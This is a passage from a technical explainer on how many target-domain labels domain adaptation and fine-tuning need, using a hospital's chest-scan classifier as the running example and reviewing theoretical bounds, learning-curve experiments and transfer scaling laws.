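The adversarial version needs an accurate domain classifier, because if the classifier outputs 0.5 for every scan, D is zero however different the hospitals are. Vural and Karaca assume that the classifier can distinguish the hospitals whenever the features are poorly aligned. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, since the feature layers and the domain classifier change at the same time.

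These are upper bounds without matching lower bounds, so the hospital shouldn't use the formula to decide how many examples to label. As in a single domain, a wider network may need no more labels than a narrow one. The advice to lower α when target labels are scarce is more credible, since two different bounds support it and it is easy to test, as Vural and Karaca do in simulations.

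## Pretraining on source data and fine-tuning on target labels

An aligned network trains on both hospitals' scans at once, and its guarantee has to cover every weight in both domains. With fine-tuning, training on the first hospital's labels sets most of the weights, and training on the second hospital's labels changes only what has to differ. If little has to differ, few target labels should be enough. Several theorems formalize this under different assumptions about what the hospitals share.

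### Dividing the parameters between source and target

The simplest assumption is that both hospitals need the same features and differ only in the output layer. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse this case for squared error. Their method finds the features and output layers that together best fit T source tasks, for instance T different findings. It then freezes the features and fits a new output layer to the target labels. With k features, one output and a noise variance of 1, the excess error is at most of order

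C/n_S + k/n_T,

where C is the complexity of the class of feature networks and n_S counts the labels of all source tasks together.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove a bound with the same two parts for other losses and for output functions that need not be linear. For a linear output, and without constants and logarithms, it is

(1/ν) × √((C + Tk)/n_S) + √(k/n_T).

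Tk appears because each source task needs its own output layer, and ν measures how diverse the source tasks are.

Take a feature network with a million parameters, 512 features and 10 outputs. The output layer has 512 × 10 weights and 10 constants, which makes 5,130 numbers. If we use the number of parameters as the complexity and extend the formula of Du and colleagues to ten outputs, the bound becomes 1,000,000/n_S + 5,130/n_T. An excess error of 0.1 then requires:

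| Source labels | Target labels |
| --- | --- |
| None, so the target labels train the whole network | 10 million |
| 100,000 | No number is enough |
| 11 million | 560,000 |
| 20 million | 103,000 |
| Unlimited | 51,000 |

With unlimited source data, fine-tuning needs about 200 times fewer target labels than training from scratch. The bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues gives the same ratio but much larger numbers (at an excess error of 0.05, 2 million target labels for fine-tuning and 400 million for training from scratch).

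The second row shows that when the features are frozen, more target labels can't reduce the source term, which is 10 with 100,000 source labels. Frozen features give a better guarantee than training from scratch only while n_T is smaller than n_S, because the two bounds differ only in whether the million is divided by n_S or n_T. As in a single domain, the absolute numbers are far too high for real networks.

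Pretraining can also reduce the number of target labels needed when there are many features. Du and colleagues analyse a wide two-layer ReLU network, trained with a penalty on large weights, in which only the output layer changes for the target. The target term then depends on the features' variance in their most variable direction, whereas the corresponding term for training from scratch depends on their total variance. If the features vary equally in 100 directions, training from scratch needs about 100 times as many target labels.

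### Source tasks must use every feature

Low source error guarantees good features only if the source tasks together depend on every feature that the target task depends on. Suppose the relevant features are the density of a shadow and the size of the heart. The first hospital has labels for ten findings, and only one of them depends on heart size. A network that ignores heart size does badly only on that finding, so its average source error rises by a tenth of its error there. If the target finding depends on heart size in the same way, an average source error of 0.01 can become a target error of 0.1, so ν is about 0.1. If no source finding depends on heart size, ν is zero and there is no guarantee, however many scans the first hospital has.

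Du and colleagues require the output weights of the source tasks to cover all k directions about equally. Their theorem for linear features also needs at least 2k source tasks, which is 1,024 tasks for 512 features. One dataset with many classes can replace many tasks under a similar condition. A collection of photographs with 1,000 classes comes close to meeting that condition, but a source with one yes-or-no label for pneumonia does not. The pneumonia source can still help a hospital detect pneumonia, but for a different reason, which is that the best weights barely change between source and target, as in the bounds based on the distance Δ.

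The diversity assumption replaces an older one, that the tasks are a random sample from a population of tasks. Both papers explain that under the older assumption, the error contains a term that more scans can't reduce, of order 1/√T, where T is the number of source tasks. With 16 source findings, 1/√T is 0.25, whether each finding has a thousand labels or a million.

The theorems for nonlinear features also assume that inputs have the same distribution in every task. They cover only a restricted kind of conditional shift, such as between hospitals that have the same mix of scans but labelling rules that differ in the output layer. For linear features, Du and colleagues allow the input distributions to differ if the source inputs vary at least c times as much as the target inputs in every direction. The source term then grows by a factor of 1/c, so c = 0.1 requires ten times as many source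 labels to compensate.

### Fitting an offset to the target

Ren and colleagues assume instead that the target function is a common function plus a deviation. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a deep ReLU network on the labelled data of all groups, source and target, to predict the average outcome for each input.
2. Subtract its predictions from the target labels, and train another network on what remains, called the offset.

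The final prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs. With n labels in total, of which n_T come from the target, the squared error is at most of order

n^(−2s/(2s + d)) + n_T^(−2s′/(2s′ + d′)),

up to logarithmic factors. The theory treats each function as a composition of simpler ones, and the hardest of these sets the rate. For the pooled function it has smoothness s and d inputs, and for the offset s′ and d′.

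This rate holds only if the two stages use separate data. If both stages use the target labels, the theorem divides the pooled term by the target's share of the data, so a 1% share makes the term 100 times larger. Ren and colleagues suspect that this factor is an artifact of the proof, because in practice the method does better when it reuses the labels.

The two-stage rate is faster than the target-only rate if the offset is simpler than the target function and the pooled data are plentiful enough. In one of their examples, the target and pooled functions have smoothness 1 and ten inputs, while the offset has smoothness 3/2 and four inputs. With a million labels in total and the constants set to 1, the errors are:

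| Target labels | Error from target labels alone | Error from two stages | Target labels that match it alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 5,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 82,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 350,000 |

The pooled term is 0.10 in every row, so target labels beyond the first few hundred add little.

These gains depend heavily on how we describe the functions. The functions in the example depend on the inputs only through sums, such as |x₁ + … + x₁₀ − ½|. A sum is easy to learn, and the rest of the function has a single input. If we describe the functions this way, the same theory gives an error of about 0.01 from 1,000 target labels alone and 0.006 from two-stage training, a much smaller gain. Ren and colleagues state that their values are illustrative and that the bounds apply to classes of functions, not to particular ones.

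Pooling the data and subtracting the pooled function can each leave a simpler function to learn. Suppose the outcome in two groups is a shared function of two inputs plus a deviation that depends on three others, and the deviations cancel on average. The pooled function then depends on two inputs and the offset on three, while the target function depends on all five. But if the target supplies a fixed share of the data and the pooled function is as hard to learn as the target function, the method reduces the error by at most a constant factor.

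The offset network takes the raw inputs rather than the pooled network's features, so the gain comes only from having a simpler function left to learn. This matters if the hospitals' functions depend on the same complicated feature with different weights. Suppose the pooled function is twice some feature and the target function is three times that feature. The offset is then the feature itself, which is as hard to learn from raw inputs as the target function, whereas refitting the pooled network's output layer would only change the weight on that feature.

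The theorem also assumes overlap, meaning that for every input, the probability that it came from the target is within a constant factor of the target's overall share of the data. Raw chest scans violate this assumption because a network can identify which hospital almost every scan came from.

### Fine-tuning from several starting points

Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, derive the fine-tuning update from assumptions about how the data are generated. They assume that the label causes the features, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, and that all relationships are linear. They consider three ways the source and target domains can differ. Each case has a different starting model and a different limit on what the target labels can change.

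In an additive shift, a hidden factor such as a new scanner adds variation to the features along r directions, and it may affect the label too. Unlabelled scans are enough to find these directions, because the features vary more along them in the target data than in the source data. The starting model doesn't use these directions, and fine-tuning then uses the target labels to fit r numbers.

In a sparse shift, changes in the relations among the features alter the best weights of only r features. The method starts from the weights that ordinary least squares gives on the source data and penalises the total absolute change from them, which leaves most of them unchanged. It needs no unlabelled target data.

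The remaining case is a change in how the label affects the features, for instance when a disease looks different in another population. This case requires several source domains, and the differences among them must include the kind of change seen in the target domain. The starting model uses combinations of features that relate to the label in the same way in every source. Fine-tuning on the target labels then adjusts r directions, or r + 1 without unlabelled target data.

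In all three cases, the excess error is of order r/n_T, up to logarithms, once the other data are plentiful. With d features, methods that use only target data have an excess error of order d/n_T in the worst case, even with unlimited unlabelled target data. If d = 100, r = 5 and constants are set to 1, reaching an excess error of 0.05 takes 100 target labels instead of 2,000. In the additive case, about 2,000 labelled source examples and as many unlabelled examples from each domain are enough to achieve this. Lower bounds show that no method can do much better than r/n_T, although for changes in the label's effect the proof covers only methods that don't use unlabelled target data.

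A hospital that doesn't know the type of shift can fine-tune from each candidate starting point and keep the model with the lowest error on held-out target labels. Ha and Chen correctly describe the penalty for choosing as logarithmic in the number of candidates, but it falls slowly as the number of held-out labels n grows. With M source domains, choosing adds an error of order √(ln(M/δ)/n). For four sources and δ = 0.05, reducing this error to 0.05 takes about 1,750 held-out labels, far more than the 100 for fine-tuning.

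In simulations, far fewer held-out labels were enough. Ha and Chen used 100 features, 100 target labels for fine-tuning and 100 more for tuning and selection. The excess errors were:

| Method | Additive shift, r = 5 | Sparse shift, r = 5 | Change in the label's effect, r = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start that ignores directions with extra variation | 0.28 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| Source model, few weights changed | 1.14 | 0.075 | 2.07 |
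| Source model, all weights changed slightly | 1.07 | 0.43 | 1.95 |
| Start that is stable across sources | 54.6 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| Choice on held-out labels | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Target labels alone, 2,000 to 2,500 of them | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.09 |

Among the fine-tuned starting points, the one from the matching method always did best, and one from the wrong method could be hundreds of times worse. Least squares trained on 100 target labels alone had errors above 1,000, but this baseline is unfairly weak because least squares fits the noise exactly when there are as many labels as features. A penalty on large weights would have helped it a great deal.

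The gains were smaller on real measurements. One task was to predict the dry matter of mangoes from infrared spectra, with 60 target labels for fine-tuning. For one new variety, the best fine-tuned model had a squared error of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for a model trained only on target labels and 1.21 for the source model. For transfer from unripe to ripe fruit, the model chosen using held-out labels had an error of 1.5, compared with 2.1 for the target-only model. The fine-tuning methods also used 120 target labels for tuning and selection, so training the target-only model on all 180 would have been a fairer comparison.

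### Choosing what to retrain

A hospital with a pretrained network can update the output layer, some of the layers, a low-rank correction to each layer, or all the weights. A low-rank correction adds to a weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. For a 512-by-512 layer and rank 4, these have 512 × 4 and 4 × 512 entries, so the target labels set 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. For a network with four such layers and ten outputs, the options compare as follows:

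| Part retrained | Numbers that the target labels set |
| --- | --- |
| Output layer | 5,130 |
| Output layer and a rank-4 correction to each hidden layer | 21,500 |
| Output layer and the last hidden layer | 268,000 |
| All weights | 1.06 million |

These counts overstate the labels needed when training stays close to the pretrained weights, because a small change to a million weights can be a simpler correction than a large change to a few thousand. In the mango experiments, changing all the weights slightly worked about as well as changing few of them. Under the simulated sparse shift, changing all the weights slightly gave nearly six times the error of changing few.

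Which option needs the fewest labels depends on whether the pretrained features already contain what the target needs. Ren and colleagues compare several options in a simulation with five groups, ten inputs and the same input distribution in every group. The outcome is a shared function plus a nonlinear function specific to the group. For the smallest group, which has a fifteenth of the data, the squared errors were:

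| Labels in the group (about) | Pooled network, no fine-tuning | New output layer | Offset network | Network trained on the group alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.80 |
| 280 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.81 |
| 570 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.0090 | 0.022 |
| 1,700 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.0045 | 0.0091 |
| 2,800 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.0040 | 0.0089 |

The other groups' data grow in proportion from row to row. With 57 labels, fine-tuning did not help, although the differences among the first three methods are within the noise. With 570 labels, the offset network was as accurate as a separate network trained on 1,700, so using the other groups' data reduced the number of labels needed by about two thirds. A new output layer helped much less, presumably because the pooled features don't contain the group's own function.

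In two simulations with 30 groups and about 1,400 labels per group, the benefit of a new output layer depended on how the groups differed. In one, each group distorts some of the hidden factors behind the inputs in its own way, and a new output layer gave about 70% of the offset network's improvement over the pooled network. In the other, each group's outcome also depends on three inputs that are mostly irrelevant to the other groups, and a new output layer gave only about 30% of that improvement.

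The choice matters less when strong features are already available. Ren and colleagues also predicted people's ages from face photographs, using 512 features from an existing face-recognition network and treating ethnic groups as domains. The offset method had the lowest squared error, 59.6, compared with 61.4 for a new output layer and 63.1 for separate networks. The typical error differed by only about 0.2 years between the best and worst methods.

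This evidence, together with the theorems, suggests some starting points:

| Likely difference at the target | Update to try first |
| --- | --- |
| The same features count, with different weights | Output layer |
| A few known features have changed their meaning | Sparse change to the source weights |
| A scanner adds a few patterns of variation | A few directions found from unlabelled scans |
| A simple extra effect, in inputs that overlap | Offset network |
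| Features the source never needed | Deeper layers or all weights, with more labels |

There is less evidence on low-rank corrections. Ha and Chen cite studies in which fine-tuning changes large networks mostly within a small subspace of the weights, which suggests that such corrections lose little. But their experiments use linear models, and Ren and colleagues did not test low-rank corrections. Retraining only early layers is also plausible when a new scanner changes the contrast of every image, because an early layer could undo the change before it reaches the later ones.

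### Signs that fine-tuning is failing

If pretraining has missed useful features, the error from training only a new output layer levels off as target labels increase, while the error from retraining more of the network keeps falling. In the five-group simulation, the new output layer still had an error of 0.019 with 2,800 labels, nearly five times that of the offset network. More source scans labelled for the same findings are unlikely to fix this, but source labels for other findings might, because they make the source tasks more diverse.

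Retraining all the weights on few labels can distort good features. A new output layer starts with random weights, so its first corrections push the feature layers in arbitrary directions, and a few hundred labels may not be enough to repair the damage. Ha and Chen note that fine-tuning can underperform under large shifts. A sign of this distortion is that the fully retrained network fits its training labels better than a network in which only the new output layer was trained, but does worse on held-out target scans. Training the output layer before the rest, as Chapagai and colleagues did, reduces the risk.

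Negative transfer can be detected only by comparing with a model trained on the target labels alone. In the five-group table, a new output layer is far better than a separate network at 280 labels but worse from 570 onwards, so a comparison made early in data collection may not hold once there are more labels. The wrong starting model can do much more harm. Ha and Chen also tested their methods on a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and light sensors, predicting the lamp's red setting from ten measurements. With 40 target labels and a change in how two of the sensor readings were related, the starting model designed for changes in the label's effect had a squared error of 5.25 after fine-tuning. Training on the 40 labels alone gave 0.054, and choosing among the starting models on 40 held-out labels gave 0.050.

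## Estimating the number of target labels by experiment

The theorems show how the number of target labels scales, but the numbers they give are too high to use for planning. The second hospital can instead measure how many labels it needs. It trains networks on increasing numbers of its own labels, with and without the first hospital's scans, and compares their errors on scans it has set aside.

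### Labels for the test set

The hospital first draws a random sample of its scans for radiologists to label, and reserves part of it for testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, a network's measured error is within t of its true error with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of test scans is at least

ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

At 95% confidence, an estimate within 5 percentage points takes about 740 scans, and one within 2 points takes about 4,600.

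The inequality has to cover every possible error rate, so it often gives a larger number than necessary. If the true error is near 10%, about 140 scans are enough to measure it to within 5 points, and 860 to within 2 points. For other uses, 740 scans are too few. To measure 20 networks at once with the same guarantee, the hospital has to replace 2/δ with 40/δ, which raises the number to about 1,340. The hospital may also want to measure the share of pneumonia cases that a network catches, and only scans that show pneumonia can be used for this. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, 740 random scans include about 250 of these, enough to measure the share to within 9 points. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, they include about nine, which are nearly useless for measuring it.

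### Measuring two learning curves

With the test scans set aside, the procedure is as follows:

1. Check that no patient has scans in both the test set and the training set.
2. Put the labelled training scans in random order and take the first 50, 100, 200 and 400. Each subset then contains all the smaller ones, so a change in error comes from the added scans and not from a fresh sample.
3. On each subset, train one network on the target labels alone and another on the same labels plus the source data. Give both the same general-purpose starting weights and the same amount of tuning. Labels used to choose settings come out of the subset and count towards its size.
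4. Repeat with at least five random orders, and average the test errors.
5. Plot both averages against n_T, with n_T on a logarithmic axis.
6. Pick an error rate and measure the horizontal gap between the curves. This is the number of target labels that the source data save at that error rate.

Training two networks at each of four sizes, with five orders of the scans, takes 40 runs. At the largest size, every order includes the same 400 scans, so the spread between repeats understates the role of chance.

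Suppose the hospital has time to label 1,140 examples, uses 740 for testing and 400 for training, and gets the results below. All the numbers here are invented.

| Target labels | Error, target only | Error, with source data | Target-only labels for the same error | Labels saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 25.0% | 15.4% | 260 | 210 |
| 100 | 20.0% | 14.0% | 400 | 300 |
| 200 | 16.5% | 12.9% | 600 | 400 |
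| 400 | 14.0% | 12.0% | 910 | 510 |

The source data save more labels as n_T grows, but fewer relative to n_T. With the source data, 50 target labels work as well as about five times as many without it, while 400 work as well as only about 2.3 times as many. A claim that source data "cut labelling by 80%" therefore means little without the error rate at which the saving was measured.

Only the first two savings come directly from the measurements. The target-only curve stops at 400 labels, so the figures of 600 and 910 depend on extending it. *The Speed-up Factor* (2026), which compares ways of choosing what to label, finds that converting performance back into a number of labels is unstable near the ends of a measured curve. It instead fits a single factor for each method, by which the label axis is stretched. A single factor wouldn't work here, because the factor falls from five to 2.3.

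### Extrapolating, and deciding when to stop

Learning curves often roughly follow a power law with a floor,

error = c + b × n^(−a),

where c is the error that remains with unlimited labels. The invented results fit 0.08 + 1.2 × n^(−0.5) for the target alone and 0.08 + 0.24 × n^(−0.3) with source data. To reach an error of 11%, the hospital would need about 1,600 target labels without the source and 1,000 with it. The two fits also cross at about 3,100 labels, which would mean negative transfer beyond that point, but this is nearly eight times the largest subset and too far away to believe.

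The floor is the hardest part to estimate. For the network with source data, floors of 5%, 8% and 10% can all match the four measured errors to within about 0.1 points, if a and b change to compensate. Chance alone typically shifts a measured error of 12% by 1.2 points on 740 test scans, so the data can't tell these floors apart. Their predictions differ a lot:

| Assumed floor | Labels for an error of 11% | Labels for an error of 10% |
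| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 850 | 2,200 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 1,700 | No number is enough |

The hospital should therefore report an interval. It can resample the random orders and the test scans, refit the curve each time and take the middle 95% of the predictions. For an error of 11%, the interval might be 800 to 2,000 labels. For an error of 10%, it would probably have no upper limit, and the hospital should then report that the pilot is too small to estimate the number needed.

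The hospital needs to know only the value of the next batch to decide whether to continue. Suppose a target label costs $20 and the network will process 20,000 scans a year. Going from 400 to 800 labels costs $8,000 and should lower the error from 12.0% to 11.2%. That avoids about 150 mistakes a year, at a cost of $54 per avoided mistake if the hospital counts only the first year. Going from 800 to 1,600 labels costs $16,000 and avoids about 120 more, at $130 each. If the hospital values an avoided mistake at $100, it should buy the first batch, refit the curve with the new labels, and probably stop there.

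### What published curves show

*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) is the closest published example to the hospital's problem. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues took frozen networks and trained only a final layer for each of 21 chest X-ray findings. They used between 5 and 1,000 positive cases, with five normal scans per positive case, and repeated every run ten times. They then fitted a power law to the runs with at most 50 positive cases and used it to calculate how many positive cases would give an AUC of 0.90. The networks included ResNet-50, which had learned its features from ordinary photographs, and XraySigLIP, which had learned them from about a million medical images paired with text.

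| Finding | Predicted positive cases, ResNet-50 | Predicted positive cases, XraySigLIP | Measured AUC of XraySigLIP with all available data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulmonary fibrosis | 2,545 | 8 | 0.99 |
| Lung mass | Over 1 million | 53 | 0.96 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Over 1 million | 67 | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Over 1 million | 2,365 | 0.86 |
| Collarbone fracture | Over 1 million | Over 1 million | 0.73 |

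Better pretraining can evidently replace thousands of labels, though the paired text may name some of the findings and so provide some labels itself. The number of labels needed also varies greatly between findings for the same network, so a hospital that has measured a curve for fibrosis has learned very little about how many labels it needs for collarbone fractures.

The predictions themselves are less reliable. Nechaev and colleagues conclude that about 50 cases are enough to forecast the final performance, and the average forecasting error falls quickly up to 50–100 cases. But for atelectasis, the fit predicted that 67 cases would give an AUC of 0.90, and the network reached only 0.81 with all the data, presumably far more than 67 cases of such a common finding. For ResNet-50, 16 of the 21 predictions are over a million cases or infinite. These are best read as meaning that this network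 won't reach the desired performance, since a pilot of 50 cases can't distinguish one million from ten million.

Finding fifty positive cases can also require labelling many scans. A random sample would need about 150 scans at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate and about 4,200 at the NIH rate.

Choosing which scans to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, compared nine selection methods on four sets of medical images. They fitted a curve to the first 30% of each labelling run and used it to predict how many labels a ResNet-18 would need for a given accuracy. For 95% accuracy on brain scans, they predicted 1,800 labels with random selection and 895 with the method they recommended. Across the four datasets, the recommended method needed 21% to 59% fewer labels than random selection. The 82% reduction that the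 paper highlights is relative to a particularly poor method.

They also calculated how much the predicted number of labels changes when the accuracy target is raised or lowered by 5 points. For randomly selected brain scans, the predictions for the lower and upper targets differed by about 7,100 labels, more than the 5,000 images available for training. A clinic that hasn't decided what accuracy it needs can't expect a precise estimate of how many labels it needs.

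*Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) studies how many training sizes must be tested to estimate a learning curve. For motion-sensor data with more than two classes, a logarithmic curve fitted to about four sizes predicted the rest of the learning curve to within 5% on four of six datasets. With nine sizes, it was within 2% on all six. A logarithmic curve has no upper or lower limit, so it can't be used to estimate final accuracy, although the paper suggests this. The evidence supports using it to estimate accuracy within the range of sizes studied.

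### Experiments on aligned networks

The experiments on domain alignment measure how the number of examples must grow with the size of the network. In the first of these, *An Experimental Study of the Sample Complexity of Domain Adaptation*, Karaca, Akgül and colleagues (2023) varied the number of layers that MMD aligns, the dimension of those layers and the number of training samples. The smallest number of samples that kept target accuracy at a fixed level grew quadratically with both the number of layers and their dimension. A larger target weight α also worked better as the number of target samples increased.

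Vural and Karaca extend this work, so the two sets of results are not independent. They begin with two shallow models, to check their general bound:

- The synthetic task has two classes of points in a plane, with 400 samples. Two different geometric transformations produce the source and target data. The experiment doesn't learn the alignment. It takes the correct transformations, adds a controlled error to them, and trains a linear classifier on the result. On 1,000 test points, target error fell roughly as 1/√n_T and rose roughly in proportion to the alignment error. Small values of α worked better with few target labels and large values with many.
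- The face task uses 3,240 computer-generated images of ten people, in nine poses and 36 kinds of lighting. Frontal faces are the source, and three other poses, up to nearly a profile view, are the targets. After a linear alignment, the error of a support vector machine fell with more labels from either domain, again roughly as one over the square root of their number.

Vural and Karaca's experiments on deep networks use MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, as the source and MNIST-M, which has 59,000 digits on coloured backgrounds, as the target. One network uses MMD to align the two domains in several fully connected layers, and the other is the adversarial network of Ganin and colleagues. Vural and Karaca kept both in the overfitting regime, where extra depth or width lowers target accuracy. They found the smallest number of source examples that kept accuracy at a chosen level as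 the network grew. Quadratic curves fitted the results for depth and width in both networks.

This is weaker support for the L²w² theorem than it seems. A quadratic polynomial can fit most smoothly rising curves, including a straight line, and the fit was not compared with other growth rates. Some points are linear extrapolations, used where a run would have taken too much computing. The source and target also share all their layers in these experiments, whereas the theorem allows separate ones. The pattern may not hold at all outside the overfitting regime, as with the widened ResNet-18 that improved with no extra labels.

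More importantly for the second hospital, the quadratic growth is in n_S and N_S, and the deep experiments didn't measure how n_T or N_T has to grow. Their result about target labels is that the best value of α rose roughly as √n_T in both networks. Those runs used only about 240 labelled source images, so they don't show whether the same rule holds for a source with 100,000 labels.

### Benchmarks with one or three labels per class

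Researchers usually test semi-supervised adaptation with a small, fixed number of target labels. *Source-free Semantic Regularization Learning for Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) and *A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) both use one or three per class. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs, so n_T is 65 or 195. The usual subset of DomainNet has 126 classes, so n_T is 126 or 378. The remaining target training images are available without labels.

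These benchmarks rank methods at a given n_T, but they can't show how many labels a task needs. They test only two values of n_T, which is too few to fit a curve with a floor, and measuring the horizontal gap requires a target-only network trained on far more labels.

"One label per class" also leaves out the labels needed to find examples of every class. If 65 classes are equally common, it takes about 310 random images on average to include all of them. At the NIH rate of pneumonia, it takes 250 random scans on average to find three positive ones. Choosing settings and testing require additional labels.

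*CP-JDOT* (2026) is closer to a hospital's situation because, besides the two object benchmarks, it tests transfer between collections of skin-lesion images, with ten labelled target images per class. It also uses half of a separate labelled set of target images to calibrate the network's uncertainty estimates and the other half for testing. This separation prevents calibration from making the test result look better than it is. A "10-shot" result of this kind therefore relies on more target labels than the ten per class.

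### Scaling laws for transfer

The horizontal gap became well known through language models. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained transformers on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they measured how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed from scratch to reach the same loss. With n characters of Python for fine-tuning and p parameters, the saving was about

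19,000 × n^0.18 × p^0.38 characters.

For 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters, this gives about 140 million characters, or 470 times the fine-tuning data. The paper's plot shows a factor of about 1,000 for the same case, so even a good fit can be off by a factor of two. Because the exponent of n is small, ten times as much fine-tuning data raises the saving by only 50%. Pretraining on an equal mix of text and other programming languages gave a larger constant and a smaller exponent, 0.096.

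The pretraining and fine-tuning data are both unlabelled text or code, and the task is to predict the next piece of it, so none of these numbers is a count of labels. Hernandez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to supervised learning, so their multipliers are not a sound basis for estimating a number of labelled scans.

The law also holds only when data are scarce, up to about a tenth of what a model needs to come within 1% of its best loss. With much more data, pretraining made small models worse, and fine-tuning on 10 or 100 times the amount a model would normally need didn't fix this. This effect, "ossification" in the paper's terms, is a form of negative transfer, although better tuning might have prevented it.

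Later papers predict the test loss directly, which avoids converting losses back into amounts of data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the loss as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning data for several language datasets, but again involves no labels. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) also fits the test loss, for vision tasks. It finds that the amount of pretraining data matters most, then model size, and that the amount of fine-tuning data has a comparatively modest effect. Such a ranking depends on how widely the experiments varied each quantity, and a hospital that can't collect millions of images may control only the amount of fine-tuning data.

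*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) applies the law of Hernandez and colleagues to labelled data. The team pretrained transformers on 2.3 million heart recordings labelled for six diagnoses, then fine-tuned them on six other labelled tasks. The saving here is measured in labelled examples. It grew as n_T^1.78 to n_T^2.59 on three tasks close to the original diagnoses, but only as n_T^0.42 for detecting structural heart disease. Doubling the target labels therefore multiplied the saving by between 3.4 and 6 on the three close tasks and by 1.3 for structural heart disease.

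The exponents don't mean the same thing in the two laws. For text and code, Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller exponent of n as a sign of closer domains, whereas for heart recordings the closer tasks have larger exponents. Larger models saved more data in the first study and less in the second. An exponent above 1 also can't hold for long as the number of target labels grows, because a fixed source dataset would have to be worth an ever larger multiple of them. It probably means that the networks trained from scratch had stopped improving, so that a small difference in loss corresponded to a huge difference in the number of labels. The exponents seem specific to each experiment, so a hospital can't use one for its own planning.

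### What spoils the estimate

The same heart-recording paper shows how much the target-only baseline matters. On PTB-XL, one of its sets of labelled recordings, transformers trained from scratch had average AUCs of 0.71 to 0.83. A small convolutional network trained from scratch reached 0.919, slightly above the 0.913 of ECG-FM, a pretrained transformer about 200 times its size. Pretraining therefore appears to save many labels on these tasks when the baseline is a transformer trained from scratch, but it may save almost none when the baseline is the small convolutional network. Pretraining did help in predicting a patient's sex, where the best AUC from scratch was 0.823 and ECG-FM reached 0.941. The hospital should use the best target-only method it can find as its baseline, even if that method's architecture differs from that of the network with source data.

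Tuning on the test labels makes a network look better than it is. Suppose the hospital tries 20 settings that all have a true error of 12% and keeps the one with the lowest error on its 740 test scans. If the results vary independently, the chosen setting's measured error will be about 2.2 points too low on average. That is more than the drop in error from doubling the target labels from 200 to 400 in the invented example. The bias also distorts the horizontal gap if one network is tuned more than the other.

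A sample that doesn't represent the target's patients gives the wrong curve, however many scans it contains. Common examples are samples that come from one month or one scanner, were labelled by one radiologist, or include extra positive cases. If a network misses 20% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of clear scans, its error is 15% on a half-and-half sample but 10% at the NIH pneumonia rate. Scans selected by active learning are unrepresentative by design. They can be good for training, but the test set has to be a separate random sample.

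Extrapolating a learning curve past a plateau can underestimate or overestimate accuracy. In the experiments of Machnio and colleagues, the curve fitted to one selection method's results on skin-lesion images levelled off at 54.7% accuracy, but the network reached 68.7% with all the labels. Other curves flatten after the pilot ends, and a few get worse before they improve. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, reports that such ill-behaved curves are more common than researchers had thought. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that extrapolation from pilot data varies in accuracy and improves when researchers add similar external data to the pilot.

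The hospital can test its extrapolation before relying on it. It fits the curve to the subsets of 50, 100 and 200 labels and predicts the error at 400, which it has already measured. Because the curve has three unknowns, it will usually pass through all three fitted points, so only the fourth tests the prediction. If the prediction misses by more than chance can explain, any prediction for 800 labels is a guess, and it is safer to label another 100 scans and repeat the test.
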